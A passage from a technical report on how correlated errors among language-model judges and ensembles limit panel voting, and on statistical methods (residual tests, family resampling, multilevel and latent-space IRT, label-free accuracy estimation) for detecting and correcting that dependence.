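Adding judges doesn't help much. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* extended the test to 32 judges on the same three tasks and still found only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. This rose to 2.3 to 3.8 when the goal was to match the full spread of human answers instead of the most common one.

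Choosing judges from different companies is not a reliable remedy either. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel each combined judges from different families, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number fell to 1.93. In Gorbett and colleagues' data, errors were less correlated across families, but this made little difference to the share of false claims that both models accepted. That share fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading verdicts from the models' activations, and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. The second model's accuracy can matter more than how closely it is related to the first.

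Judges of different kinds can still make the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared three language models with Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts and writes no text. On the items where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with 50.3% expected under independence. Some of this agreement may come from the human labels, because the raters may have followed conventions that the instructions didn't mention. That could also explain why Jev and all three language models gave lower average grades than the raters on six of the seven sets of graded items.

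Careful selection can still improve a panel. In the study of 32 judges, replacing one or two judges in a panel of the five or seven most accurate raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and made the errors more diverse. The replaced judges ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, and their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. The strongest judges had largely duplicated each other's judgments. However, the search for replacements used the human labels, so an evaluator without any could not repeat it.

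### When every model fails

A system that selects among models' answers can't be right on an item that every model gets wrong. Chen uses this fact to limit how accurate such a system can be. If β is the share of items that every model gets wrong, then a majority vote, or a router that sends each question to one model, has an accuracy of at most 1 − β. The limit doesn't apply to a system that reads the models' answers and writes a new one.

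All 67 of Chen's models missed 17 of the 330 MATH-500 problems, which gives a β of 0.052. The best single model got 83.6% of the problems right, so a perfect selector could gain at most 11.2 points. To test whether the correlations between pairs of models would have predicted this β, Chen fitted a multivariate normal model to all of them. It predicted 0.023, less than half the observed rate.

The 95% confidence interval for β is wide, from 0.030 to 0.081, because there were so few joint failures. The prediction corresponds to about eight problems. About nine grading errors, whether faulty answer keys or right answers that the grading program failed to recognize, would be enough to produce the difference. Chen found a similar excess on programming problems, but every model failed on only five of those 63 problems.

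#### Why pairwise correlations miss it

Pairwise correlations can't determine β. Chen proves this with two cases, each involving three models that err half the time. In the first, each pair of models errs on a different quarter of the items while the third model is right, and no model errs on the remaining quarter. In the second, each model errs alone on a different quarter, and all three err on the remaining quarter. In both cases, any two models err together on a quarter of the items, as independent models would, so every φ is zero. But β is 0 in the first case and 25% in the second.

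The same problem arises with positive correlations. If five models each err on 20% of items and their errors are independent, all five fail together on 0.2⁵ of the items, or 1 in 3,125. If φ is 0.39, as in Kohli's panel, that rate depends on where the correlation comes from.

One possibility is a beta-binomial model, in which difficulty follows a beta distribution and the models err independently given the item. With mean p and correlation φ, the distribution has parameters a = p(1/φ − 1) = 0.313 and b = (1 − p)(1/φ − 1) = 1.251, and the probability that all five err is

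[a(a+1)(a+2)(a+3)(a+4)] / [(a+b)(a+b+1)(a+b+2)(a+b+3)(a+b+4)] = 0.037,

or about 1 in 27. Another possibility is that 8.9% of items defeat every model, perhaps because of a common misconception, and that each model errs independently on 12.2% of the others. The error rate and φ are the same as before, but all five now fail together on about 1 item in 11.

| How errors arise | Two models both wrong | Five models all wrong | Majority of five wrong | 67 models all wrong |
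|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 4% | 0.03% | 5.8% | almost never |
| Smoothly varying difficulty, φ = 0.39 | 10.2% | 3.7% | 16.5% | 0.2% |
| Some items defeat every model, φ = 0.39 | 10.2% | 8.9% | 10.3% | 8.9% |

If difficulty varies smoothly, an additional model always has some chance of succeeding, so β keeps falling as the panel grows. If no model can solve some of the items, β levels off above zero. Data on pairs of models can't distinguish these two cases, but the difference between them grows as models are added. Chen saw this pattern in random subsets of the 67 models. A simpler one-factor normal model predicted joint failure correctly for two models but underestimated it by a factor of about 2.5 for all 67.

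A panel with a higher β can still have a more accurate majority vote. In the table, the panel with more joint failures does, because its remaining errors are independent and voting removes most of them. To find out how well a panel votes, an evaluator should therefore measure the majority vote's accuracy directly on labelled items.

#### High ceilings

The share of questions that at least one model gets right limits how much can be gained by choosing among the models' answers, but a high share doesn't mean large gains are achievable. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Fifteen random guesses on four-option questions would include the right answer 98.7% of the time, so the 98.4% figure is weak support for the paper's conclusion that the models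 collectively know the answers.

Chen also had little success in approaching the ceiling. On a mix of easier benchmarks, where the ceiling was 96.7%, Chen trained or prompted four routers to pick the best model for each question. One scored 90.6% on held-out questions, compared with 90.1% for the best single model, and the other three gained nothing or did worse.

### What panels are good for

The comparisons with the best judge are demanding, because an evaluator without labels doesn't know which judge is best. Kohli's nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so the panel's 72.0% was 4.5 points above the expected accuracy of a judge picked at random. Kohli makes the same point about an earlier proposal by Verga and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that panels of smaller models outperformed single large judges on six datasets.

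The best judge can also change with the task. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the strongest judge of whether a summary was faithful to its source but one of the weakest of whether it was complete. A panel protects an evaluator from relying on the wrong judge for a task. The paper's system, which picks a new panel for each item, did better than fixed panels and the best single judge.

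Averaging a panel's scores also reduces biases that only one judge has. If one judge in five gives its own family's answers 10 extra points, their average score rises by only 2. But averaging doesn't reduce the bias at all when all five judges favor long answers by 10 points. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) measured bias in ratings of sentiment and toxicity, and found that panels of two different models were less biased than single judges, with little further benefit beyond three models. Averaging will leave most of a bias that most judges share, such as the tendency described earlier to overstate the scores of weaker models.

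Voting works best when the members are about equally good. Chen formed all 455 possible panels of three from 15 models. On average, a panel's majority vote scored 10 points below its best member on MMLU-Pro and 2 points below on the mix of easier benchmarks, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. Chen then compared panels drawn from six models of similar accuracy with repeated answers from the best single model. With three answers each, the mixed panels scored 2.7 points higher on average and were ahead in all 60 ways of splitting the data. Errors correlated at 0.42 between members of the mixed panels, compared with 0.80 between repeated answers from one model.

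*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) likewise finds that agreement between different models identifies right answers more accurately than agreement among repeated answers from one model of similar accuracy. But agreement among repeated answers can better indicate whether the chosen answer is right.

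## How can dependence be detected and corrected?

To test for dependence, evaluators first need to state why unrelated models would err together, for example by assuming that each model has a single ability and each item a single difficulty. If errors overlap more than those assumptions predict, evaluators can keep one model per family, resample whole families, or add the dependence to the statistical model. All of these remedies require knowing, or correctly guessing, which models are related.

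### The limit on any test

A set of models is exchangeable if swapping any of them leaves the probability of every pattern of errors unchanged. In the 1930s the statistician Bruno de Finetti proved a theorem which implies that, if such a set is unlimited, there is a hidden quantity u for errors on a random item. Given u, the models err independently, each with probability u. The probability that k particular models all err is the average of uᵏ. For two models this is p² + Var(u), where p is the average of u. This is Eckhardt and Lee's formula with u as the difficulty.

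Real sets of models are finite and rarely exchangeable, but *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) proves a more general result that covers them. Whatever the joint distribution of m models' right and wrong answers, the answers are independent given some hidden quantity with at most 2ᵐ values. One such quantity is the full pattern of right and wrong answers. Once we know it, every result is certain, so learning one result adds no information about another. Conditioning on this pattern fits any data perfectly but doesn't explain any dependence between the models.

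A test therefore needs a null hypothesis that limits what the hidden quantity can be, and the choice can strongly affect the result. Jo and colleagues reanalyzed answers from the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used. When their null hypothesis included only model ability, the leftover errors of most pairs were strongly correlated. When they added a difficulty for each item, the correlations shrank substantially and some became slightly negative. As they gave each model more separate abilities, the correlations approached zero.

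The choice of models also affects whether dependence is detected. When Jo and colleagues fitted abilities and difficulties to OpenAI's models alone, those models looked almost uncorrelated. Their correlations appeared when the researchers added other developers' models. In the first fit, the estimated difficulties had absorbed the shared errors, as in the earlier case of one base model's descendants.

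Part of this effect is simple arithmetic. A residual is a result (0 or 1) minus its predicted probability. In a standard one- or two-parameter fit, the estimated difficulty of an item makes the residuals on that item add up to zero across models. If m models have residuals of equal variance v and average covariance c, the variance of their sum is mv + m(m−1)c = 0, so the average correlation is

c/v = −1/(m−1).

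The average residual correlation is −0.11 for ten models, however closely related they are, so it can't show that a whole set of models shares errors. Only differences between pairs of models are informative.

### What fresh seeds can separate

Repeating part of the process with new random choices shows how much those choices matter.

| What the evaluator repeats | What this isolates | What remains mixed together |
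|---|---|---|
| Answers from one trained model | Randomness in answering | Luck in training, the corpus, difficulty |
| Fine-tuning from one base model | Luck in fine-tuning | The base model, the corpus, difficulty |
| Training from scratch on one corpus | Luck in the whole training run | The corpus, difficulty |
| Training on separately drawn corpora | The effect of the particular corpus | Difficulty, including misconceptions found in all such corpora |

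Repeated answers are easy to collect, and they show more accurately than single answers how alike two models are. In this report's first example, models A and B had a φ of 0.25. If their errors come from randomness in answering, averaging many answers per item gives both models an error rate of 0.4 on every hard item and 0 on every easy one, so their error rates correlate perfectly across items. But more answers from A and B can't show whether the hard items are hard for all models or only for models trained on similar text.

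Retraining with fresh seeds takes more compute and has a similar limit. Jo and colleagues trained 40 random forests to predict people's incomes, including groups that differed only in their random seeds. When analyzed alone, the forests looked uncorrelated because the estimated difficulties accounted for what they had in common. The correlations appeared only after the researchers added other kinds of models.

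### Testing residuals and shuffling errors

The standard check in psychometrics is Q3, which Wendy Yen introduced in 1984. It is the correlation between two items' residuals across respondents. Turning the correctness matrix on its side gives the same check for two models:

1. Fit an IRT model to the correctness matrix.
2. Subtract the predicted probability of a right answer from each result.
3. For two items, correlate their residuals across models. For two models, correlate their residuals across items.
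4. Simulate many matrices from the fitted model, so that all answers are independent given ability and item parameters. Refit each matrix and repeat steps 2 and 3.
5. Compare the real correlations with the simulated ones. To allow for the number of pairs, compare the largest real correlation with the largest in each simulated matrix.

Refitting in step 4 is needed to reproduce the negative average that fitting creates. Simulation also avoids a fixed cutoff, which would have different false-positive rates in different data sets. For example, the chance that two unrelated items have a Q3 above 0.20 is about 2% with 100 models and almost zero with 1,000.

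*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) found average Q3 values close to zero between items. After adjustment, about 1% of item pairs exceeded 0.20 on HellaSwag, a reading and commonsense benchmark, and 0.2% did on GSM8K. This is good evidence that few items depend strongly on each other, but it doesn't test whether models do. A low Q3 doesn't prove independence for items or models. *The Course Difficulty Analysis Cookbook* (2025), which applies the method to university courses, calls it a necessary but not sufficient criterion. Because Q3 is a pairwise correlation, it can also miss failures that involve three or more models.

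An evaluator can also test a pair of models without fitting an IRT model:

1. Estimate each item's difficulty from other models, preferably from other families.
2. Sort the items into narrow difficulty bands.
3. Within each band, shuffle one model's results among the items. This keeps its accuracy in the band but breaks any link with the other model's errors.
4. Count the shared errors, and repeat the shuffle many times.
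5. Calculate the p-value as (1 + the number of shuffles with at least as many shared errors as the real data) / (1 + the number of shuffles).

The bands determine what the test can detect. Suppose A and B each err on 200 of the 500 hard items in a 1,000-item benchmark. They would share about 80 of these errors if they had learned from separate corpora, and about 125 if they had learned from the shared corpus described earlier, which covered the facts for half of the hard items.

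With separate bands for easy and hard items, shuffling produces 80 shared errors on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. The test then correctly finds no dependence between the models with separate corpora and detects it between those with a shared corpus. With one band for all items, shuffling produces only 40 shared errors, so even the models with separate corpora appear dependent. If the evaluator instead estimates difficulty from other models trained on the shared corpus, the hard items split into those the corpus covers and those it doesn't. Shuffling then produces 125 shared errors, and the test fails to detect the dependence.

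### Refitting and resampling by family

If an evaluator suspects that related models are distorting a result, the simplest check is to remove them:

1. Group the models by known or suspected origin.
2. Keep one model from each group and refit.
3. Repeat with different representatives.
4. As a control, remove the same number of models at random from outside the groups.

The control is important because removing any models reduces statistical power. It made Ali's removal of sibling models informative. However, removing siblings also discards real differences between them.

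Resampling whole families keeps all the models but corrects the standard errors:

1. Draw families at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set.
2. Include every member of each family drawn, as many times as the family was drawn.
3. Recalculate the result, refitting any IRT model.
4. Repeat many times, and use the standard deviation of the results as the standard error.

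Resampling families works well only when there are many families and none dominates. In the earlier example, ten unrelated models appeared once each and another model appeared ten times. Suppose the repeated model and five of the others pass an item. Resampling rows then gives a standard error of 10 percentage points for the success rate, and resampling families gives 18, but the actual standard error is 26. As before, keeping one row per distinct model works better.

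Statistics about pairs need similar care, because pairs that share a model are not independent. Tieman and Markou therefore resampled their 38 models instead of the 703 pairs, and Gorbett and colleagues shuffled family labels among models instead of among pairs. Both methods account for each model appearing in many pairs, but still treat the models themselves as independent.

### Adding families to the model

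Multilevel IRT adds a term for each combination of family and item:

P(model i answers item j correctly) = σ(θᵢ − bⱼ + u_{f(i),j}).

Here f(i) is model i's family, and u is positive if the item is easier for that family than expected from its members' abilities. The analyst usually assumes that the u terms are normally distributed and estimates their variance, τ², from the data. Siblings share u, so their errors are correlated under the fitted model. The method assumes that the analyst has grouped the models correctly, that different families are independent, and that siblings are independent once u is fixed. Two near-copies within a larger family violate the last assumption.

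*INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a study of multilingual evaluation, uses a regression in which each model family has its own average accuracy and its own effect of model size. These family terms account for some families being better overall, but because they are the same for every item, they don't account for models in the same family missing the same items.

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, estimated family-by-item effects on five benchmarks for Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi models. They adjusted for between 8 and 128 dimensions of ability, which could also remove some family effects. They then split the uploading accounts into two halves and estimated the effects separately in each. The two sets of estimates had median correlations of 0.31 to 0.59, higher than in any of 500 shuffles within groups of similar items.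 The effects are therefore not just noise, but they could come from weights, data or the habits of people who fine-tune a given model.

Zheng and Yang also rescored the models using the half of the items with the smallest family effects, keeping the same mix of topics and difficulty. Overall rankings barely changed. But on MMLU-Pro, 47% of cross-family pairs originally within one point of each other swapped places, compared with 18% in random tests of the same length. Three other benchmarks also showed clearly more swaps than random tests did, but WinoGrande didn't. No family gained consistently across benchmarks. Zheng and Yang claim only that the order of nearly tied models depends on which items the benchmark includes, not that the selected items give a truer ranking.

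#### Positions instead of families

The latent space item response model (LSIRM) doesn't need family labels. It places every model and item on a map, and the chance of success falls as the distance between them grows:

P(model i answers item j correctly) = σ(θᵢ + βⱼ − ‖zᵢ − wⱼ‖).

Here βⱼ is the item's easiness, and zᵢ and wⱼ are the two positions. If θᵢ + βⱼ = 2, the chance of success is 73% at a distance of 1 and 27% at a distance of 3. Siblings with similar error patterns end up close together. The method assumes that a map with few dimensions, usually two, captures all the remaining dependence.

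Luo and colleagues tested this on 100 models by hiding some of their results and predicting them. They compared LSIRM with a version that had no map but let each model's accuracy vary by task and correct answer. Adding the map reduced the average log loss from 0.354 to 0.332, so the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the actual result rose from 70% to 72%. The gain was small but appeared in all ten tests.

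Better prediction doesn't necessarily give a better ranking. In a separate experiment, Luo and colleagues scored 17 models in two ways, by the letter they chose and by the text of the option they preferred. The two rankings correlated at 0.98. After they modelled the letter effects and removed them from the letter-based scores, the correlation fell to 0.88.

LSIRM alone doesn't correct the standard errors either. If 100 sibling models share one point on the map, the usual fit still counts them as 100 respondents when it estimates the items' positions. An evaluator who needs standard errors for models in general should still resample families.

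### Estimating accuracy without labels when judges are related

The methods for rating judges without an answer key went wrong when judges A and B were near-copies. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) allows for groups of similar judges. In its model, each group has its own hidden answer, which its members copy with independent mistakes, and the groups' hidden answers are independent given the truth.

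The method finds the groups from the covariances between judges' answers, where r_AB is the covariance between judges A and B. If judges A, B, C and D are independent given the truth, then r_AB·r_CD = r_AD·r_BC. For each pair of judges, the method adds up how far apart the two sides of this equation are over all choices of the other two. It puts pairs with large totals in the same group, estimates each group's hidden answer, and combines those answers as if the groups were independent judges.

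Suppose we add a fourth judge, D, to the earlier example. D is right on 80% of items and errs independently, as C does. The covariance is 0.92 for A and B, 0.36 for C and D, and 0.24 for every other pair. The products 0.92 × 0.36 = 0.33 and 0.24 × 0.24 = 0.06 differ, so the judges can't all be independent. But the covariances fit two explanations equally well. Either A and B are near-copies, or A and B are independent judges with 98% accuracy while C and D share errors. An evaluator with no labels and no knowledge of where the judges came from can't tell which explanation is right.

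Jaffe and colleagues tested their method on programs that look for mutations in cancer genomes. The table gives the average of the error rates on the two classes.

| Data set | Majority vote | Method assuming independence | Method allowing groups | Best single program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 2.8% | 1.7% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| S2 | 4.0% | 2.8% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| S3 | 4.3% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 2.5% |

Allowing groups helped each time, though the best single program still did better on S2. In simulations with 20 classifiers, the method nearly matched the best possible combination when the related group had up to six members. With larger groups, it identified the relationships less reliably.

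#### Separating quality from shared biases

Language-model judges may also share a bias without falling into separate groups, for example if they all prefer long answers. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) treat the judges' scores as the result of true quality plus such hidden factors. They split the inverse of the judges' covariance matrix into S − L, where S represents a few direct links between particular judges and L represents a small number of hidden factors that affect many judges.

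One version, CARE-SVD, treats the strongest factor in L as quality. This assumes that quality affects the judges' scores more than any shared bias does, which an evaluator may doubt. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify the right factor when the assumption is uncertain. Another version, CARE-Tensor, looks for three groups of judges that are independent given both quality and the shared bias, and uses patterns across all three groups.

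They tested both versions with 11 to 20 small open-weight judges. The table gives accuracy on classification and preference tasks. The second column gives the highest accuracy among the other methods, including Dawid and Skene's.

| Data set | Majority vote | Best other method | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot-Arena | 51.7% | 55.1% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments | 69.1% | 73.9% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
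| PKU-BETTER | 70.1% | 73.4% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU-SAFER | 69.8% | 73.5% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 62.6% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summarize | 60.0% | 71.8% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

CARE-Tensor beat every other method on five of the six tasks. CARE-SVD did worse than a simple majority vote on three of them, so the choice of version matters, but an evaluator without labels can't check which is more accurate. On six sets of numerical ratings, CARE-SVD had the lowest error each time. Its largest reported improvement was 26.8% over majority voting, on the UltraFeedback data. On the same data, its improvement over averaging the ratings was 9%.

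### Does choosing diverse models help?

Evaluators can choose less closely related models instead of correcting for dependence afterwards. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how much this helps.

In Gorbett and colleagues' data, pairing models from different families made errors less correlated but hardly changed how often both models accepted a false claim. This is partly because two of the five families contained only one model each, and these two models were less accurate than average. They could appear only in cross-family pairs, which made those pairs look worse. The next table leaves them out. It divides the share of false claims that both models accepted into the part expected from independent errors and the part due to correlation, for two ways of reading verdicts from activations.

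| Reading method | Pairs | Expected if independent | Due to correlation | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of class averages | Same family | 4.9% | 4.9% | 9.8% |
| Difference of class averages | Different families | 5.1% | 3.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic regression | Same family | 3.8% | 4.6% | 8.4% |
| Logistic regression | Different families | 4.1% | 4.3% | 8.4% |

About half of the shared errors would have remained even if choosing another model family had removed the correlation completely. The one gain, of 0.9 points, disappeared when Gorbett and colleagues compared only models of similar size. Individual pairs of models varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%.

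Tieman and Markou chose models by how they write instead of by family, using the compression measure described earlier. For two models' answers x and y to the same open-ended prompt, it starts from this distance:

distance = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)),

where C is the compressed length and xy is one answer followed by the other. They adjusted this for the distance between the same answers with their bytes shuffled, which removes the effects of length and of how often each character occurs. From all 501,942 possible panels of five models, they took the 200 most diverse and compared them with equally capable panels on ten benchmarks.

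With majority voting, the diverse panels gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than the others (11.4 per 100 questions compared with 12.7) and slightly more right answers (72.4 compared with 71.6). On the remaining questions, no answer had three votes. If an answer needed four votes, the diverse panels answered fewer questions and were no more accurate on those they answered.

The results are closer than they look, because a fall from 9.8% to 8.9% is also a reduction of about one in ten, though it was less consistent. Tieman and Markou had several advantages that explain the difference. They compared panels of equal accuracy, so a weaker but more diverse model couldn't cancel out the gain. They picked extreme panels by measured behavior rather than by family name, which is a poor guide to how alike two models are. Their questions also had several possible answers, so diverse models that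 were all wrong could still split their votes, whereas two models that are wrong about a true/false claim always agree.

The studies suggest that diversity helps modestly if evaluators measure it and don't give up accuracy for it. Even this modest benefit may depend on which models are available, since all the panels were drawn from the same 38 models.

#### A lower bound without labels

Gorbett and colleagues also detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers or assuming independence. They pair each claim with its complement, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" with "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two", so that exactly one of the two is true. If two models each accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one. The share of claim pairs where this happens is a lower bound on how often both models accept the false claim.

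Suppose both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim. The evaluator can be sure that both models were wrong in those 6. In the other 4, at least one model rejects the true claim, so the answers don't prove that both were wrong. If both reject it, their answers look the same as those of two models that are right.

The method detects more shared errors when models contradict themselves more often, so a low count may mean only that the models are consistently wrong. After the researchers adjusted for a tendency to say "yes", the method found 30% to 78% of the shared errors in models' text outputs, depending on the dataset. For verdicts read from activations, the range was 5% to 77%. No method can raise the bound using unlabelled verdicts alone without assumptions about which claims are true.

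### What an evaluation report should disclose

Readers need information about where models came from to check or redo any of these corrections. For each model, the report should give:

- the exact version, the base model, and any models merged into it;
- any teacher models, and any models that wrote or rated its post-training data;
- known sources of training data, and whether they contained the benchmark's items;
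- which of these facts the developer confirmed, which the evaluator inferred, and which remain unknown.

The report should also include the correctness matrix, the answers the models chose, and the rule for grouping models into families. Jo and colleagues recommend that evaluators justify their choice of models and null hypothesis, and compare results under several reasonable null hypotheses.

Knowing the models' lineage can change how an evaluator interprets a result. When Jo and colleagues estimated two abilities for each model instead of one, the Hugging Face models formed two clusters, which matched developers and model families better than strengths in different subjects. An evaluator who didn't know the models' origins could have mistaken the clusters for evidence of a second ability and concluded that the models' errors were independent.

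Model names can only partly substitute for this information. Zheng and Yang had to infer families from names, which rarely identify a model's teacher. Grouping by company would put the two HELM models with almost identical wrong answers in separate families, so family resampling would treat them as independent.

Undisclosed training data limit even an evaluator who groups the models perfectly. If every available model learned the same falsehood, they all fail the items that depend on it. These items get very high difficulty estimates in IRT, the error creates no difference between family effects, and every resampled set contains the same error. A human answer key can expose the error, but evaluators who don't know what the training data contained can't identify its cause.
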